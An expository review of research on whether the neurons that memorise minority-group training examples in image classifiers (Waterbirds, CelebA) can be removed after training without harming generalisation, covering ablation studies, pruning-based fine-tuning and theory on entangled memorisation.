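# Can the neurons critical for minority examples be separated from generalising features?

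## What it means to memorise a minority example

Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures that researchers use to study why image classifiers fail on rare kinds of example. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and every picture is a composite. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an older photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the rest the opposite background. That makes four groups of very unequal size, with the counts that You, Dai and colleagues give in *The Silent Majority*:

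| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |

The background here is a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the label in the training data without causing it. The two small groups are minority groups, parts of the training data where the usual link between the cue and the label fails. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. To do better, it needs generalising features, such as the shape of a bill, which help on new images as well as on the training images.

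Neural networks trained on Waterbirds are more accurate than the background rule, but they fail on the same kinds of image. They can classify every training image correctly, including the 240 minority examples, and still misclassify many new minority images. A natural explanation is that the network has memorised the minority examples in its training set. Some researchers also trace this memorisation to a handful of neurons, which raises the possibility of deleting it. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what "memorise" means.

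### Why the average looks fine

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average error on the training set as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $h$ the network and $\ell$ a penalty for a bad prediction. Every image has equal weight, so the 240 minority images make up 5% of the total, and the network can easily fit the other 95% by using the background.

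Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in this way until it classified 100% of the training images correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it did worst on, was 60.0%. The two figures can differ this much because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, so low accuracy on a small group such as waterbirds on land barely reduces it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports similar figures for ordinary training, with 97.3% average accuracy and 62.6% worst-group accuracy.

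The other common test bed is CelebA, a set of 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair and the spurious feature is gender. It has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Gender almost determines the label for men, 98% of whom are not blond, but is a weak cue for women. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

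### Fitting and memorising

A network has fitted a training image if it classifies that image correctly. If it does so using features that also work on new images, calling the image "memorised" would be misleading. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use the word informally for when a large network fits the minority images perfectly but seems to do so through patterns that do not generalise.

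They also built a toy model in which such a pattern is easy to see. Each example has a core feature that tracks the label noisily, a spurious feature that tracks it cleanly for the majority, and a long list of $N$ random noise values. The classifier is linear, and its weights on the noise values have the form

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$$

When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so the term $\alpha_i x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$ changes the prediction on example $i$ and almost no others. A classifier can put zero weight on the core feature, use the spurious feature for the majority, and memorise each minority example with a nonzero $\alpha_i$. Training in this model favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Relying on the noisy core feature would require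 memorising many majority examples, so relying on the spurious feature and memorising the few minority examples gives smaller weights.

In the toy model, one could delete the memory of a single example without affecting anything else. But the model includes private noise for each example, and real networks are not designed that way. Even in the toy model, each memory is a direction, a weighted combination of many inputs, rather than a single coordinate.

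The definition that most later work builds on comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. It compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

$S$ is the training set, $S \setminus i$ is that set without example $i$, and $A$ is the training procedure. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 100 networks are trained with a picture of a gull pasted onto a bamboo forest, and all of them classify it as a waterbird, but only 30 of 100 networks trained without it do. The score is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

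So memorising comes in degrees, and it depends on the rest of the dataset as much as on the example. If the dataset had fifty more gulls in forests, the score would probably fall. The formula compares networks with one another, so it doesn't show where in a network the label might be stored. A search for critical neurons examines the inside of one network, and the stand-ins below are attempts to connect the score to that search.

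### Cheaper stand-ins

Computing the score exactly is infeasible at any scale. Estimating each score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs per example, or nearly half a million runs for the small Waterbirds dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduce this number by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then in the training set of some networks but not others, so the same runs give estimates for every example. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, similarly use predictions on held-out examples as a signal of memorisation.

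Researchers who want to look inside a network often use methods that need even less computation. One option is to plant mislabelled examples, as *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) does. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", almost nothing else in the data will lead a network to that answer. If the network gives it anyway, researchers can tell without retraining that the example's memorisation score is near 1. However, a mislabelled frog is not very representative of a correctly labelled minority example, such as a gull in a forest. A network could fit the gull by learning about bills, but the frog has no comparable feature that supports its label.

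The alternative is to measure the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy on a group. Feldman shows that, averaged over random draws of the dataset, the mean memorisation score equals the expected gap. This is because, averaged over examples, the first term of the formula is training accuracy and the second is accuracy on examples the network did not train on, which is what a test measures. The same reasoning applies within a group, as long as its training and test images are alike and adding or removing one image makes little difference.

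In the 2019 result, accuracy on the worst group was 100% in training and 60% on new images, which gives a mean score of about 0.4. The network would have classified roughly six in ten of those training images correctly without training on them. Saying that it memorised the minority is therefore at best a partial description, even of this textbook case.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, who claim that a few critical neurons memorise the minority groups, define memorisation by this gap. The network in their main neuron experiments had these accuracies:

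| Group | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.4 |

The gap is far larger for the minority groups, as the claim requires, but it is much smaller than 40 points because this network never fully fitted its minority images. It classified 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly, and only 88 of the 184 landbirds on water. By Feldman's measure, there was only a modest amount of memorisation that any neuron could be responsible for.

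### Three kinds of rarity

Papers on imbalanced data often run together situations that may need different explanations.

A whole class can be rare. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond people make up 15% of CelebA. Even without a misleading cue, a network tends to predict the common label for ambiguous examples because that label is correct more often.

A group within a class can be rare even when the class is common. The 184 landbirds on water belong to the most common class in the data, but they are hard to classify because water backgrounds usually appear with the other label. *Change is Hard* (2023) separates spurious correlation from attribute imbalance. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is associated with the label during training but not at test time. In attribute imbalance, an attribute is rare, as snowy backgrounds would be if only a few birds of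 both classes had them.

Finally, a single example can be odd, either because it is atypical (correctly labelled but unlike most of its class) or because its label is wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, complain that current work confuses atypical examples with noise, which is hard to avoid in practice. Feldman and Zhang found atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled examples among the images with high memorisation scores.

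The 56 waterbirds on land are a rare group inside the rarer class, and the waterbird label is unreliable. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds, which they attribute to similar species names, and that some pictures had several birds in them because the background photograph already had one. Jo and colleagues counted three mislabelled species. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still includes Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so a careless text search is a likely cause.

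A few wrong labels matter more here than they usually would. A meadowlark on a forest background, mislabelled "waterbird", is put in the smallest group. In training, a network can fit that image only by memorising it or by learning something false about meadowlarks. In the test set, where half of all waterbirds appear on land, a network that correctly calls such a bird a landbird is marked wrong. After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cleaned the data, ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the 60% published in 2019. The two figures come from different training runs, so the cleaning may not account for all of the improvement. But if the newer network also fitted its training set completely, about half of the 40-point gap between training and test accuracy on that group has gone.

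### The question in testable form

A neuron is one unit of a network. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, "neuron" here means a whole channel, which is a small filter that sweeps across the image and maps where a pattern such as leaf texture occurs. In a layer with 256 input channels and 3×3 filters, each neuron has 2,304 weights.

Ablation means setting a neuron to zero in a trained network and checking what changes. If the network classified 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly before the ablation and 33 after, its accuracy on that group fell by 10.7 percentage points. A neuron is critical for an example or group if ablating or disturbing it changes the prediction more than doing the same to other neurons.

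Whether an ablation flips a prediction depends partly on the prediction's margin, which is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers the "waterbird" score by 0.5 on two pictures. A gull on the sea that scored 9 for "waterbird" and 2 for "landbird" is still classified as a waterbird, but a gull in a forest that scored 5.0 and 4.8 is now classified as a landbird, even though the neuron contributed the same amount to both "waterbird" scores.

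These terms make the question testable. Is there a set of neurons whose removal erases the fit to minority training examples without reducing accuracy on new examples, including minority ones?

"Erases the fit" should mean that training accuracy on the minority group falls to that group's test accuracy, not to zero. A network that had never seen a particular waterbird on land would still often classify it correctly, and a clean removal ought to preserve that ability. In the network that You and colleagues studied, removing only the memorised part would reduce the number of correctly classified training images from 39 to about 32 for waterbirds on land, and from 88 to about 66 for landbirds on water. Accuracy on new images would stay the same in all four groups.

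If deleting the neurons also lowers accuracy on new minority images, those neurons helped the network generalise as well as memorise. This entanglement would be less surprising if Feldman is right that networks must memorise rare examples to predict well.

The question is about post-hoc removal, which means deleting neurons after ordinary training has finished. If the answer is no, a different kind of training might still keep the neurons critical for minority examples separate from generalising features from the start.

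## The view that a few removable neurons carry the minority examples

Some researchers think the neurons critical for minority examples can be cleanly, or almost cleanly, removed after training. They think a network handles the majority with most of its neurons and fits the exceptions with a handful, so finding that handful and switching it off would affect little else. The idea was first applied to deliberately wrong labels, where it is easiest to test, and only later to minority groups.

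### Counting the neurons behind one prediction

A common belief before 2023 was that networks memorise odd examples in their last few layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* tests that belief in several ways on networks trained with 10% wrong labels. In one test, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, then retrained only that layer on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network at some point during retraining again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though those images were not used in the retraining. The other layers already contained whatever the network needed to reproduce the wrong labels, so the researchers looked for something smaller than a layer.

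Their search starts from one training image that the network has fitted, and counts how many neurons they have to remove before the prediction changes. At each step it picks the neuron $j$ in layer $l$ with the highest score:

$$\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell(\bar{h}(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(\bar{h}(x_k), y_k)\right)\right]_j$$

As before, $\ell$ is the penalty for a bad prediction, and $\theta_l$ is the weights of layer $l$. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the difference in the round brackets changes with those weights. Subtracting the average penalty over the training data (in practice, over a random batch) makes the search less likely to choose neurons that every image depends on. The search then sets the chosen neuron's output to zero, recomputes the scores for the modified network and chooses again, until the prediction changes to another class.

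The bar over $h$ means the network's output is averaged over five copies of the image, each with random noise added. Tiny, carefully chosen changes can fool most image networks, and without the noise the search might exploit that weakness instead of finding the neurons that normally produce the answer. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking removal at each step and never goes back, so its count is an upper limit on the minimum number of removals needed.

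The researchers ran the search on ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images and averaged the counts over 30 training runs. The network's prediction flipped after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Fewer than ten removals were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled images. Removing the critical neurons for a mislabelled image also left accuracy on the rest of the training set about ten points higher than removing those for a correctly labelled one. The critical neurons were spread across many layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

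The counts can also be used to detect bad labels. When images are ranked from fewest removals needed to most, a mislabelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one 89% of the time. Two existing methods, which track how early a network learns an example and how soon it forgets it, do so 87% and 93% of the time.

This is good evidence that the fit to a wrong label depends on fewer neurons than an ordinary prediction does. The ten-point difference in collateral damage is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing sixteen channels would usually do more harm than removing five, whichever channels they were. The counts are also for one image at a time. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so mislabelling 10% of them gives 5,000 wrong labels. At five channels each, with none shared, these would take 25,000 channels, and a ResNet-9 has only a few thousand. Many of the critical channels must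 therefore matter to several images.

The same researchers repeated the layer experiments on atypical images with correct labels, which are closer to minority examples. They found that they could reset any layer and retrain it on typical images alone, and the network would still classify the atypical ones correctly, whereas a couple of layers had seemed to matter for mislabelled images. They concluded that networks spread the memory of atypical examples more widely than the memory of wrong labels. Another explanation is perhaps that the features a layer learns from typical images are good enough for many atypical ones. Either way, the result for wrong labels may not apply to minority examples such as gulls in forests.

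### From wrong labels to minority groups

You et al. (*Nature Communications*, 2025) made that step by analogy with mislabelled examples. Minority examples are atypical almost by definition, and networks predict them, like mislabelled ones, better in training than on new images. They proposed that the whole network learns the majority examples, making its predictions on them robust, while a small set of critical neurons memorises the minority examples, making those predictions fragile.

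Bayat and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why such memories would do harm. They argue that a network that relies on a spurious feature and memorises the exceptions can bring its training loss down to zero. After that, learning better features can't reduce the loss any further. For example, once a network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, learning to recognise bills would not lower its loss.

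To look for critical neurons, You and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and ranked all its channels by two criteria. One was the gradient of the loss on a group:

$$v(i,j) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(D_j)}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of weights in neuron $i$ and $D_j$ is the set of training images in group $j$. A channel ranks high for a group if the length of $v(i,j)$ is large, meaning small changes to the channel would change the loss on that group a lot. The other criterion was magnitude, the length of $z_i$, which doesn't depend on any image. Most channels in the top 0.01% by one criterion are also in the top 5% by the other.

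You and colleagues then zeroed the top one, two or three channels and measured the change in training accuracy. With the gradient ranking, the largest change in a minority group was 11.96 percentage points, and the largest in a majority group was 2.15. But each group has its own gradient ranking, so the channels they zeroed for landbirds on water may differ from those they zeroed for landbirds on land. The figures therefore don't measure how zeroing the minority's critical channels affects accuracy on the majority.

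The magnitude ranking avoids this problem because it picks the same channels for everyone. Its results also come with the corresponding changes on new images, which makes them the most useful numbers in the study. The table gives the size of each change in percentage points:

| Channels zeroed | Images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
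| 1 | Training | 1.00 | 4.90 | 3.57 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Test | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Training | 0.57 | 3.07 | 7.15 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Test | 1.51 | 2.48 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Training | 0.94 | 1.63 | 10.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Test | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The figures have no signs, but You and colleagues write that training accuracy on the minority groups fell in nearly all of their experiments.

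Zeroing three channels removed 10.7 points of the 12.7-point gap between training and test accuracy for waterbirds on land, and changed accuracy on new images by only 0.3 points. This is close to a clean removal, and the view would be well supported if every result were like it.

Landbirds on water had a similar gap, 12.2 points, and zeroing the same three channels changed their training accuracy by 1.6 points and their test accuracy by 2.2. For this group, the channels mattered at least as much to new images as to the training images. When You and colleagues zeroed five channels, the training change for landbirds on water rose to 20.7 points. This is far more than the gap, so the removal must have made the network misclassify some images that it could have classified without memorising them. The change for waterbirds on land shrank to 4.6 points.

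The losses don't add together as they should if each extra channel held extra memories. Removing a large channel may instead bias the network towards one of the two labels, which would hurt one minority group and spare or even help the other. The figures can't rule this out because they give the size of each change but not its direction.

You et al. also disturbed the channels in ways other than zeroing them. First they replaced the weights of the top channels with small random values (a standard deviation of 0.005), averaging over ten random draws. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points in the minority groups and changed by at most 2.6 points in the majority groups. They note that such small values make this nearly the same as zeroing, but the detailed results of the two experiments match poorly. With the three largest channels randomised, accuracy fell by 10.0 points for landbirds on water and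 3.5 for waterbirds on land, almost the reverse of what zeroing did. The minority groups are more sensitive in both experiments, but which minority group loses more accuracy seems to depend on small differences in procedure.

In another experiment they kept the original weights and added random noise of the same size. When they chose channels by gradient, accuracy fell by less than one point in the minority groups and less than 0.1 points in the majority groups. When they chose channels by magnitude, it fell by up to 9.1 points for waterbirds on land and at most 0.9 points in either majority group. With more noise on the gradient-ranked channels, training accuracy on the minority groups changed by up to 2.3 points and test accuracy by at most about half a point. The broad pattern therefore holds across several kinds of damage, although fragile predictions would also produce much of it.

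The layer-by-layer version gave similar results. You et al. zeroed the top three channels in each convolutional layer, one layer at a time, and the minority groups generally lost more accuracy than the majority groups. The sensitive channels were spread over several early layers, not the last few, which is consistent with the earlier results on wrong labels.

A repeat of the main tracing experiment used CelebA, where the minority group is blond men. Zeroing the top channel changed training accuracy on blond men by 10.2 points, compared with 0.3 to 4.9 points in the other three groups. Zeroing two or three channels changed accuracy on blond men slightly less, by 9.2 and 9.7 points. These figures cover only training images, so they don't show whether a channel stores particular blond men or helps the network recognise blond men in general.

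### Training against a pruned copy

You and colleagues did not rest their case on ablation alone. They reasoned that if memorisation by a few neurons causes poor accuracy on minority groups, then training the network not to depend on those neurons should improve it. Their fine-tuning method works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for 40 epochs (passes through the training data).
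2. At the start of each further epoch, make a copy of the network and zero the top 0.01% of its neurons, ranked by magnitude or gradient. The other weights stay shared between the copy and the full network.
3. Make two altered versions of each training image, for example by cropping or rotating it. Feed one to the full network and the other to the pruned copy.
4. Adjust the weights so that the two outputs for the same image become more alike, and outputs for different images less alike. At the same time, train the full network to predict the correct labels.
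5. Repeat for 20 epochs and keep the version of the full network with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set.

The loss for an image in step 4 is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(r, r_p)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(r, r_k)/\tau)} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2$$

where $r$ is the full network's output for the image, $r_p$ is the pruned copy's output for the same image, and the $r_k$ in the sum include outputs for other images. The function sim measures how closely two outputs point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The last term is the squared error of the predicted label $\hat{y}$, and $\lambda$, normally 0.2, sets its weight.

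A network can lower the first term by making its output the same with or without the pruned neurons. If only those neurons supported the prediction on a gull in a forest, the rest of the network would have to learn to support it too.

The method needs no group labels to choose the neurons. For the gradient ranking, You and colleagues take the 256 training images with the highest loss, draw 128 of them at random and compute the gradient on those.

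They tested it on ResNet-50 and on ViT-Small, an image network built from transformer layers instead of convolutions. These are the worst-group accuracies on new images, in percent, with means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Pruned by gradient | Pruned by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 ± 0.45 | 77.3 ± 4.91 | 80.9 ± 4.36 |
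| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 ± 1.25 | 57.8 ± 3.58 | 55.6 ± 2.01 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 ± 2.79 | 69.6 ± 5.52 | 76.5 ± 5.74 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 ± 1.59 | 56.7 ± 3.74 | 52.8 ± 1.32 |

Every row shows a large gain, between 6 and 24 points. In nearly every case, results vary more between runs after fine-tuning than before. The 80.9% on Waterbirds is about what ordinary training reached in another study after its researchers cleaned up the bird labels.

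The pruned copy is a training aid, and You and colleagues evaluate the full network, with its critical neurons still in place and free to change. So the results don't bear directly on removing neurons after training. The starting point is also a different network from the one they traced. The traced network scored 35.7% on its worst group, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table scored 64.0%, and it's unclear whether the better network had the same kind of critical neurons.

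### Results that complicate the explanation

You and colleagues also varied the recipe, one ingredient at a time. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with pruning by magnitude, where ordinary training gives 64.0%:

| Change to the standard recipe | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.9% |
| Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in place of squared error | 71.3% |
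| Fine-tuning starts after 30 epochs | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning starts after 50 epochs | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning lasts 10 epochs | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuning lasts 30 epochs | 80.9% |
| $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 65.3% |
| $\lambda$ = 10 | 60.0% |
| 0.1% of neurons pruned | 79.9% |
| 10% of neurons pruned | 73.8% |

More than half of the 17-point gain disappears when the usual classification loss replaces squared error. Squared error can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy drops below the baseline when it dominates ($\lambda$ = 10). When the comparison with the pruned copy dominates ($\lambda$ = 0.01), the gain is about one point. The number of epochs matters even more, since the network is nine points worse than ordinary training after ten epochs of fine-tuning and seventeen points better after twenty. Fine-tuning methods are often sensitive to their settings, so these results don't refute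 You and colleagues, but they do make the gain weak evidence for any one mechanism.

The last row of the table is harder to explain on their account. Pruning 10% of the neurons removes a thousand times as many as the standard recipe, and still gives a gain of almost ten points. If the benefit came from isolating a tiny set of memorising neurons, one would expect it to disappear when the copy also loses a large number of others. (With the gradient ranking it does: pruning 10% brings worst-group accuracy down to 0.04%.)

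The choice of data for the gradient is a bigger problem for this view. If such neurons exist, gradients computed on minority images should identify them most directly, but You and colleagues found that using only those images didn't help. With 0.01% of neurons pruned, worst-group accuracy was 74.5%, against 76.6% when they used the worst-predicted images from the whole training set. With 0.02% pruned, the figures were 65.9% and 78.5%. Given how much results vary between runs, the two-point difference could easily be noise, but the thirteen-point one probably isn't. The two sets of images are likely to overlap, though, since the 256 worst-predicted images in Waterbirds probably include many of the 240 minority ones.

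The comparisons also lack an obvious control, a copy with no neurons pruned or with neurons pruned at random. Without it, one can't tell how much of the gain depends on pruning the critical neurons in particular.

### How a pruned copy reweights the data

The gain could also arise without stored examples, because comparing a network with a pruned copy of itself gives hard examples more weight in training. *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the same two-network design for this purpose. It aimed to improve learning of rare classes in unlabelled image collections, where one can't count the rare classes and give them extra weight.

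They reasoned that pruning barely changes a network's output for an image it has learned well, so the image adds little extra to the loss. If the network has learned the image poorly, the full and pruned networks disagree more, which increases the loss and gives the image more influence on training. Images from the rarer classes were heavily represented among the 1% of test images whose outputs pruning changed most. On a version of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer images than others, their method raised accuracy on the rarest third of classes from 43.4% to 52.1%. Accuracy on the most common third rose by a similar amount, from 50.1% to 58.5%.

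Jiang et al. pruned the network's smallest weights, up to 90% of the total, whereas You et al. prune the largest neurons. If the benefit depended on the critical neurons being large, it would be odd for a closely related method to help rare classes by pruning the smallest weights.

The idea that pruning exposes rare examples comes from *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019). They trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning, again removing the smallest weights, and looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common answer for about 10% of the test images. Those images were already hard for unpruned networks,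 which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. People who inspected such images also found the label wrong or inadequate 20% of the time, compared with 9% for other images.

Hooker and colleagues found that pruning makes networks worse at rare examples, though a paper by You and colleagues cites their work both for this claim and for its opposite. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on test images, which the networks could not have memorised. So the small weights were helping the networks with unusual new images, not just storing old ones.

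A theoretical paper puts the minority at the small end too. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, analysed a simplified one-layer transformer trained on artificial data, in which some features occur more often than others. They proved that a neuron learns a feature with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon_j}{\varepsilon_{\max}}$$

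where $\varepsilon_j$ is how often feature $j$ occurs and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common feature. A feature that occurs a tenth as often ends up a tenth as strong, so the neurons for rare features are small. If training temporarily masks the smallest neurons, examples with rare features get a higher loss, the updates for those features become stronger, and in the end the network can learn them about as strongly as the common ones.

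In this model, pruning helps by making the network learn the minority's generalising features better, not by erasing a memory. The setting is much simpler than a ResNet-50 and has no labels, so it can't show that fine-tuning on Waterbirds works the same way. It does show that training with pruning can improve performance on rare examples through a mechanism almost opposite to the one You and colleagues propose.

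If the fine-tuned networks had stopped memorising, the gap between their training and test accuracy on the minority groups should have closed. You et al. report the fine-tuned networks' accuracy only on new images, so the gap can't be calculated from their results. Other evidence suggests that better worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has stopped memorising. Zhang (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Memorization of Spurious Correlated Data*, found that methods that reduce a network's reliance on spurious features do not reduce how much it memorises. The minority groups in that study remained more exposed to privacy attacks on the training data.

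### Deleting the critical neurons of blond men

A more direct approach is to delete neurons from an ordinarily trained network, leave the rest unchanged and see how it classifies new minority images. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) did this with a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. They applied the greedy search from the work on wrong labels to 100 randomly chosen blond men and 100 people from the other groups.

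Predictions for blond men flipped after considerably fewer neurons were removed than predictions for other people. Removing blond men's critical neurons also did less damage to worst-group accuracy on the training set. As with the wrong labels, some of this difference is expected because fewer neurons were removed. But the result also fits badly with the idea that one small set of neurons stores the whole minority group, because removing part of that set should have hurt the other blond men in particular. If these neurons store memories, they seem more likely to store individual photographs than the group.

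Nanfack and Belilovsky then measured worst-group accuracy on new photographs after each of the removals for blond men. It rose in about 75% of cases, which is probably the best single result for the view. The rise is surprising because each removal had changed the network's answer for one blond man from "blond" to "not blond". If the removal had done this by making the network less likely to answer "blond" in general, accuracy on new blond men would have fallen. Instead it usually rose, as one would expect if the removed neurons had helped the network classify that one photograph at the expense of others like it.

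Nanfack and Belilovsky did not report the same measurement for the critical neurons of other people or for randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether 75% is unusually high. The other three groups could also lose several points of accuracy without becoming the worst, and worst-group accuracy would not show it. Removal did not help in the remaining quarter of cases, and it is unclear whether one could identify the harmful neurons without looking at the test results.

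Nanfack and Belilovsky listed two reservations. Memorisation sometimes helps a network generalise, as Feldman argued, and more study is needed on whether the neurons that generalise really memorise less. They took the result as a reason to change the training, with a method that reserves certain neurons for memorisation from the start, and did not recommend deleting the neurons that the search finds.

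## The view that ordinary training mixes the two and separation must be built in

Some researchers think that removing memorised examples after training cannot work well, however good the search for critical neurons becomes. In their view, ordinary training uses the same neurons to memorise and to generalise, so the finished network has no set of neurons that can be safely deleted. They think memorised examples are removable only if part of the network is reserved for them before training starts.

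Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the practical worry is that a model can recite private or copyrighted text. This evidence mainly concerns text that a model has seen many times, which is rather different from a rare kind of bird picture.

### Repeated stories and random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a language model with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. They repeated 100 randomly chosen stories 128 times each and included 20,000 others once. For comparison, they trained a model on data in which the repeated stories had strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) attached. Unlike these strings, the repeated stories share their vocabulary and grammar with the rest of the data.

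They then tried to remove the memorised text by zeroing neurons in the trained models. Each neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer where earlier studies had found much of a model's stored knowledge. They ranked the neurons using two methods, pruning and integrated gradients. Pruning trains a mask over the neurons, with a penalty that keeps the mask sparse. Integrated gradients raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the prediction. After zeroing the top-ranked neurons in each layer, they measured the intended rise in loss on the memorised text and any unwanted rise on new stories.

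Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings, but it removed less and did more damage on the natural stories. Pruning worked poorly on both kinds of text and also did more damage on the natural text. An earlier version of the work, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, concludes that training isolates memorised sequences in particular neurons only if the sequences are highly atypical.

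It's unclear whether that exception applies to minority groups. A gull in a forest is atypical, but a network can still fit it by its bill, so it resembles a repeated story more than a random string in this respect.

The stories also differ greatly from a minority group in their share of the data. The model sees each of the 100 stories 128 times, so they make up about 39% of all the stories it reads, whereas waterbirds on land make up 1% of the Waterbirds training set. The model probably learned something general from such a large share of its data. A model trained with the repeats predicted new stories better than one trained without them, and the losses on repeated and new stories fell together during training. So the experiment shows entanglement where one would most expect it. It also tested only two ways of ranking neurons, and a better one might do less damage.

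### A theorem about small weights

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the entanglement. They analyse a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = Wx$, where $W = W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$. The training data has one repeated example and many that appear once. Every input has a semantic part, which carries general features, and a noise part. The noise part of the repeated example, $n$, has length 1 and is at right angles to the noise part of every other example.

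Let $W^*$ be the matrix with the smallest weights that fits all the examples seen once, and assume that it uses only the semantic parts. To memorise the repeated example, the network has to change its output on that example by some vector $\Delta$. It could do this with the noise part alone:

$$W_{\text{dis}} = W^* + \Delta\, n^\top$$

This solution is disentangled, because deleting the last term would not change any other prediction. But it adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the squared size of the weights.

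The entangled alternative spreads the change over the $r$ directions that $W^*$ already uses, plus one new direction. Each gets a change of at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert/(r+1)$. Many small changes add less to a sum of squares than one big change does, and the added squared size is at most

$$\frac{2\lVert\Delta\rVert}{r+1}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i \;+\; \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{r+1}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of $W^*$ in direction $i$. The theorem assumes that $r$ is more than 2, that $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is more than 1, that $\Delta$ is at right angles to the outputs of $W^*$, and that every $\sigma_i$ is below $1/(2r)$. With $r = 9$ and $\lVert\Delta\rVert = 2$, for example, the disentangled solution adds 4 and the entangled one less than 0.6.

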